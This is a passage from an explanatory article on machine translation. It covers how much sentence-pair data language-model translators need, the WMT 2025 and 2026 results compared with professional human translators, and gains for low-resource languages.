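The formulas for learning curves all assume that more data of the same kind never hurts, so none of them allows for this. They describe systems that start with no knowledge of either language. A model that already knows both uses the pairs mainly to learn what task to perform, and a few thousand are enough for that. The MPT result suggests that a model that lacks knowledge of the languages still gains some from pairs.

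The researchers then built ALMA, a translation model, from LLaMA-2, which had learned mostly from English. They first trained it on up to 20 billion tokens of monolingual text in English, German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They then trained it on about 58,000 high-quality sentence pairs, fewer than 12,000 for each language paired with English. Most of these came from old WMT test sets, which professionals had translated.

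The 7-billion-parameter version scored an average of 16.1 BLEU points and 17.6 COMET points higher than the original LLaMA-2 when translating from English into the other five languages. The best version, with 13 billion parameters, did better on average than NLLB-54B, a much larger Meta system trained mainly on sentence pairs.

Part of ALMA's gain reflects a low starting point, because LLaMA-2 wrote poorly in languages other than English. But sentence pairs alone did not fix that weakness. BigTranslate, an earlier model, used 300 million pairs and barely beat the original LLaMA-2 except when translating from English into Chinese. The comparison is imperfect because BigTranslate started from an older version of LLaMA.

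ALMA needed far less translated text than earlier systems but more text overall, so it isn't an example of the frugality Blin wanted. LLaMA-2, the model ALMA was built on, had already processed 2 trillion tokens. At 27 tokens per sentence, that is about 74 billion sentences, compared with 14 billion in seven billion sentence pairs.

More recent open models are trained in a similar way. Shang and colleagues trained Gemma further on at most 3 billion tokens per language. Even if all of that text were parallel, it would come to only about 55 million pairs, less than 1% of Blin's figure. The best resulting models are competitive with Google Translate and Gemini 3 Pro, and beat several other open translation models.

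### What the leading systems added

Machine translation has largely moved to generative language models. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the outside entries in WMT's 2025 competition used one. In 23 entries, the developers trained an existing model further, and in eight they only wrote prompts for one. Sixteen teams used synthetic data such as back-translations. Sentence pairs are therefore still in use, but mostly to adapt a model that can already translate.

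The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that WMT's organisers simply prompted for translations. It beat the other systems in 14 language pairs.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own 2026 entry with the six strongest systems. Two of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, are general-purpose models. A third, *Lumen*, is a 14.8-billion-parameter translation model built on the general-purpose Qwen3-14B.

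The other three use extra computation for each text they translate. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a language model writes a translation and then repeatedly tries to improve it, producing a pool of candidates. Other language models compare the candidates in pairs, and the one that wins the most comparisons becomes the final translation. The titles listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26* describe the remaining two, Wayfinder and TRIVE, as "agentic" or "agent" systems that combine translations and check the result.

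The same University of Amsterdam group had entered a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in 2025, after training it on synthetic data. Its best result that year was between fifth and tenth place. The improvement can't all be due to the new method, because the language models available to the group had also improved.

*Hy-MT3*, Tencent's November 2026 paper on its translation models, better isolates the effect of extra computation by testing several models both in ordinary mode and in thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Two automatic evaluation methods, TransRubric and GEMBA, use language models as judges to score the translations from 0 to 100.

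| Model | TransRubric, ordinary | TransRubric, thinking | GEMBA, ordinary | GEMBA, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.3 | 94.1 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 86.0 | 92.1 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| Gemma4-31B | 75.9 | 84.8 | 75.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 60.0 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 63.1 |

All four models did better in thinking mode, with no new sentence pairs. The size of the gain is uncertain. DeepSeek's model is one of the two judges behind the TransRubric scores, so it helped grade its own translations. The three larger models also gained much less on GEMBA, which uses a different judge.

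### How close are they to professional translators?

We can't answer this with BLEU, because it penalises good translations that differ from the reference. WMT instead has people rate human and machine translations of the same texts.

In 2025, the English source texts contained about 37,000 words of news, fiction, social media posts and transcribed speech. The organisers used a program that predicts translation difficulty to pick hard texts in every category except fiction. Translation agencies produced the human translations. Professional annotators then marked errors and scored each passage, using MQM for two of the language pairs. Passages averaged roughly 100 words or more, and the annotators judged them in the context of the whole document.

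WMT sorts the results into clusters, which separate translations only where the ratings show a reliable difference. The human translation was in the top cluster for only six of 15 language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues list its position for 13 of them:

| Human translation's cluster | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| First | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese |
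| Second | Czech to German and Ukrainian; English to Chinese and Ukrainian |
| Third | English to Czech and Russian |
| Fourth | English to Serbian |

The amount of parallel text explains only part of this pattern. Icelandic has about a twentieth as many sentence pairs as Russian in WMT's training lists. Its human translation beat the best machine by 20 points, while at least one machine beat the Russian human translation. But Japanese also has a lot of parallel text, and its human translation was alone in the first cluster, as it was for Icelandic.

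A low rank can also mean the human translation was poor. Different agencies worked on different languages, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that this may have made quality uneven. When they had two language models rate the human translations, the Russian version got the lowest average score of the 13. Beating one agency's work on a difficult text is therefore weaker evidence than beating a top professional.

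A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the human translation was in the top cluster for seven of 11 language pairs. The drop to six of 15 pairs suggests that machine translation improved, but the languages, texts and agencies also changed.

### The 2026 ratings

In 2026, translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average rating among 44 human and machine entries. Kanojia and colleagues recalculated these results for 16 language pairs from the ratings that WMT released. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document counted equally.

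However, only six of the 16 pairs had a human version of either kind: English into Estonian, German, Icelandic and Japanese; Czech into German; and Chinese into Japanese. For three of the six, the human translation was already in the first cluster in 2025. Russian and Ukrainian, where machines had done better, had no human version in 2026. The human lead may therefore be partly due to the choice of languages.

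The lead also appears to be small. Kanojia and colleagues don't compare the best machines directly with the human translators, but they compare both with their own entry, a set of translations chosen from the output of seven models using automatic metrics.

| How their entry compared | Every passage equal | Every document equal |
|---|---|---|
| With human translation from scratch | 5.7 points behind | 11.3 points behind |
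| With the six strongest machines, in the six language pairs | 5.7 points behind | 9.1 points behind |

By this indirect measure, the best machines were level with the human translators per passage and about two points behind per document. The comparison is rough, because the human translators' scores cover only some of the texts and perhaps not all six language pairs. The second row is also a simple average over language pairs, some of which had few ratings.

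The two ways of averaging differ because of speech. WMT presented each spoken recording as a single passage, so speech made up 20% of the passages in Kanojia and colleagues' entry but 66% of its documents. People translated recordings about as well as everything else, with scores of 83.4 and 83.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 79 on recordings and 83 on all passages together, though its scores cover more languages. Annotators judged the translations against the video, while some systems relied on WMT's automatic transcript, which contained errors. Part of the machines' deficit therefore comes from speech recognition rather than translation.

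Automatic scoring would have led to a different conclusion. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rate translations from the same competition before the human scores were available. Corrected machine translations received an average rank of 1.3 and human translations from scratch an average rank of 13.3, perhaps because the model favours polished text. Annotators marked more errors per passage in the translations from scratch than in the corrected ones (1.22 against 0.81), but fewer major errors (0.30 against 0.36).

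How close machine translation is to professional quality also depends on how hard the test is. *North Small Translate* (2026), about a translation model from the AI company Cohere, describes the older WMT24++ test as "mostly 'solved'" by the best systems and the 2026 test as much harder.

### Long and specialised texts

Translating a whole document at once keeps its names, terms and tone consistent, but many models could not do it reliably in 2025. Kocmi and colleagues asked each model to translate the full document, and split it into paragraphs if the model failed or lost the paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 succeeded with 97% of full documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 95%, Claude 4 with 68% and the small Llama-3.1-8B with 27%.

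Fiction was the easiest category and speech the hardest. The fiction result is weak evidence about novels, because the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty.

Everyday commercial use involves other kinds of text. Tencent tested its previous model, Hy-MT2, on 5,000 samples from real use in ten subject areas. According to its automatic judges, 56% of the translations contained at least one accuracy error, and 21% omitted or added something. *Hy-MT3* reports that the new model cut mistranslations by 43% and omissions or additions by 74%. If those cuts apply to these shares, about 32% of the new model's translations still contain a mistranslation and about 6% an omission or addition. A professional would have to find and correct these errors before a client could rely on the text.

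Sentence pairs are still useful for specialised work, even when nobody trains a new model on them. Translation companies keep databases of their past translations, which software can search for "fuzzy matches", or sentences similar to the one being translated. A study presented at the 2026 Conference of the European Association for Machine Translation put these matches into language models' prompts. This worked better than using randomly chosen examples or none, especially for languages with little data. ModernMT, a neural system that adapts to a customer's past translations, was still better overall, though Gemini Pro beat it in six of 14 languages.

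Where mistakes have serious consequences, customers still want a person involved. The University of Edinburgh's *Future of AI* (2025) notes that the translation industry relies overwhelmingly on human translators in international law and commerce. It adds that even between English and Spanish, Google Translate sometimes fails on idioms, place names, and legal and technical terms.

### Languages with little text

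The case for collecting more sentence pairs is strongest for the thousands of languages with few translations and little monolingual text. Google Translate covers 249 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and the University of Edinburgh article describes its output for many of those 249 as good enough to get the gist but often seriously wrong.

A language model can't learn much about a language when little text in it exists. In that situation, MPT kept improving with more sentence pairs. NLLB, the system trained chiefly on pairs, also did best at WMT 2025 when translating into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal with little online text, although it only ranked between eighth and tenth.

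Tencent's models show how much translation can improve when a model is trained for specific languages. Hy-MT2 supported 38 languages and Hy-MT3 supports 102. The table gives the TransRubric scores for translation between English and 64 lower-resource languages that Hy-MT2 did not support.

| Parameters | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 67.8 | 92.7 | 25.0 |
| 7 billion | 38.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 |
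| 1.8 billion | 26.9 | 77.4 | 50.5 |

The largest Hy-MT2 model could already translate these languages somewhat, presumably because it had learned them from its general training text. The smaller models mostly could not, and they gained about twice as much. This resembles the PaLM experiments, in which chance translations mattered less for larger models. However, the gains can't all be credited to sentence pairs, because the models also differ in other ways.

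These scores may also overstate the quality of the translations. They come from FLORES-200, a collection of single sentences that has been public since 2022, so it may have been in some models' training data. WMT (2026) added Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi to its competition, but Tencent left all three out of the WMT results it reports.

Small, carefully chosen corpora are a cheaper way to improve translation. *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025) lists SMOL as the only new training corpus among the eight accepted contributions. Its makers chose English sentences that together cover many different words, added documents on a wide range of topics, and had people translate them into more than 100 languages. SMOL has about 6 million translated tokens, or roughly 50,000 per language. At 10 cents a word, translating that much costs about $5,000 per language.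 Language models translated better when developers trained them on SMOL or put examples from it into the prompt.

Like Bloodgood and Callison-Burch's Urdu experiments, this relies on choosing text that adds something new. It works best at the start, when almost every sentence contains something new, so the gain from the first 50,000 tokens is little help in predicting the gain from the next billion.

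Developers also use sources other than sentence pairs. Papers at WMT 2026 cover adding dictionaries to an English-Belarusian system, giving language models explicit grammatical knowledge, and building a Northern Sámi system from dictionaries and translation rules. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) describes an open translation system for an Amazonian language and the software for assembling its corpus.

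Fluent output in a larger neighbouring language can hide a shortage of training data. When Kanojia and colleagues let automatic metrics choose the best of up to 26 translations, 54 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh came out in the wrong language, nearly all of them in Russian. So did 63 of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, mostly in Ukrainian. The metrics had scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations. Adding a language check solved the problem, and the selected translations then came within about three points of the strongest systems for Kazakh but remained nine points behind for Belarusian.

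The 2026 test had no human translation for either language, so the ratings can't show how far even the strongest systems are from professional quality. Measuring this would require the same scarce translators who could write new sentence pairs.
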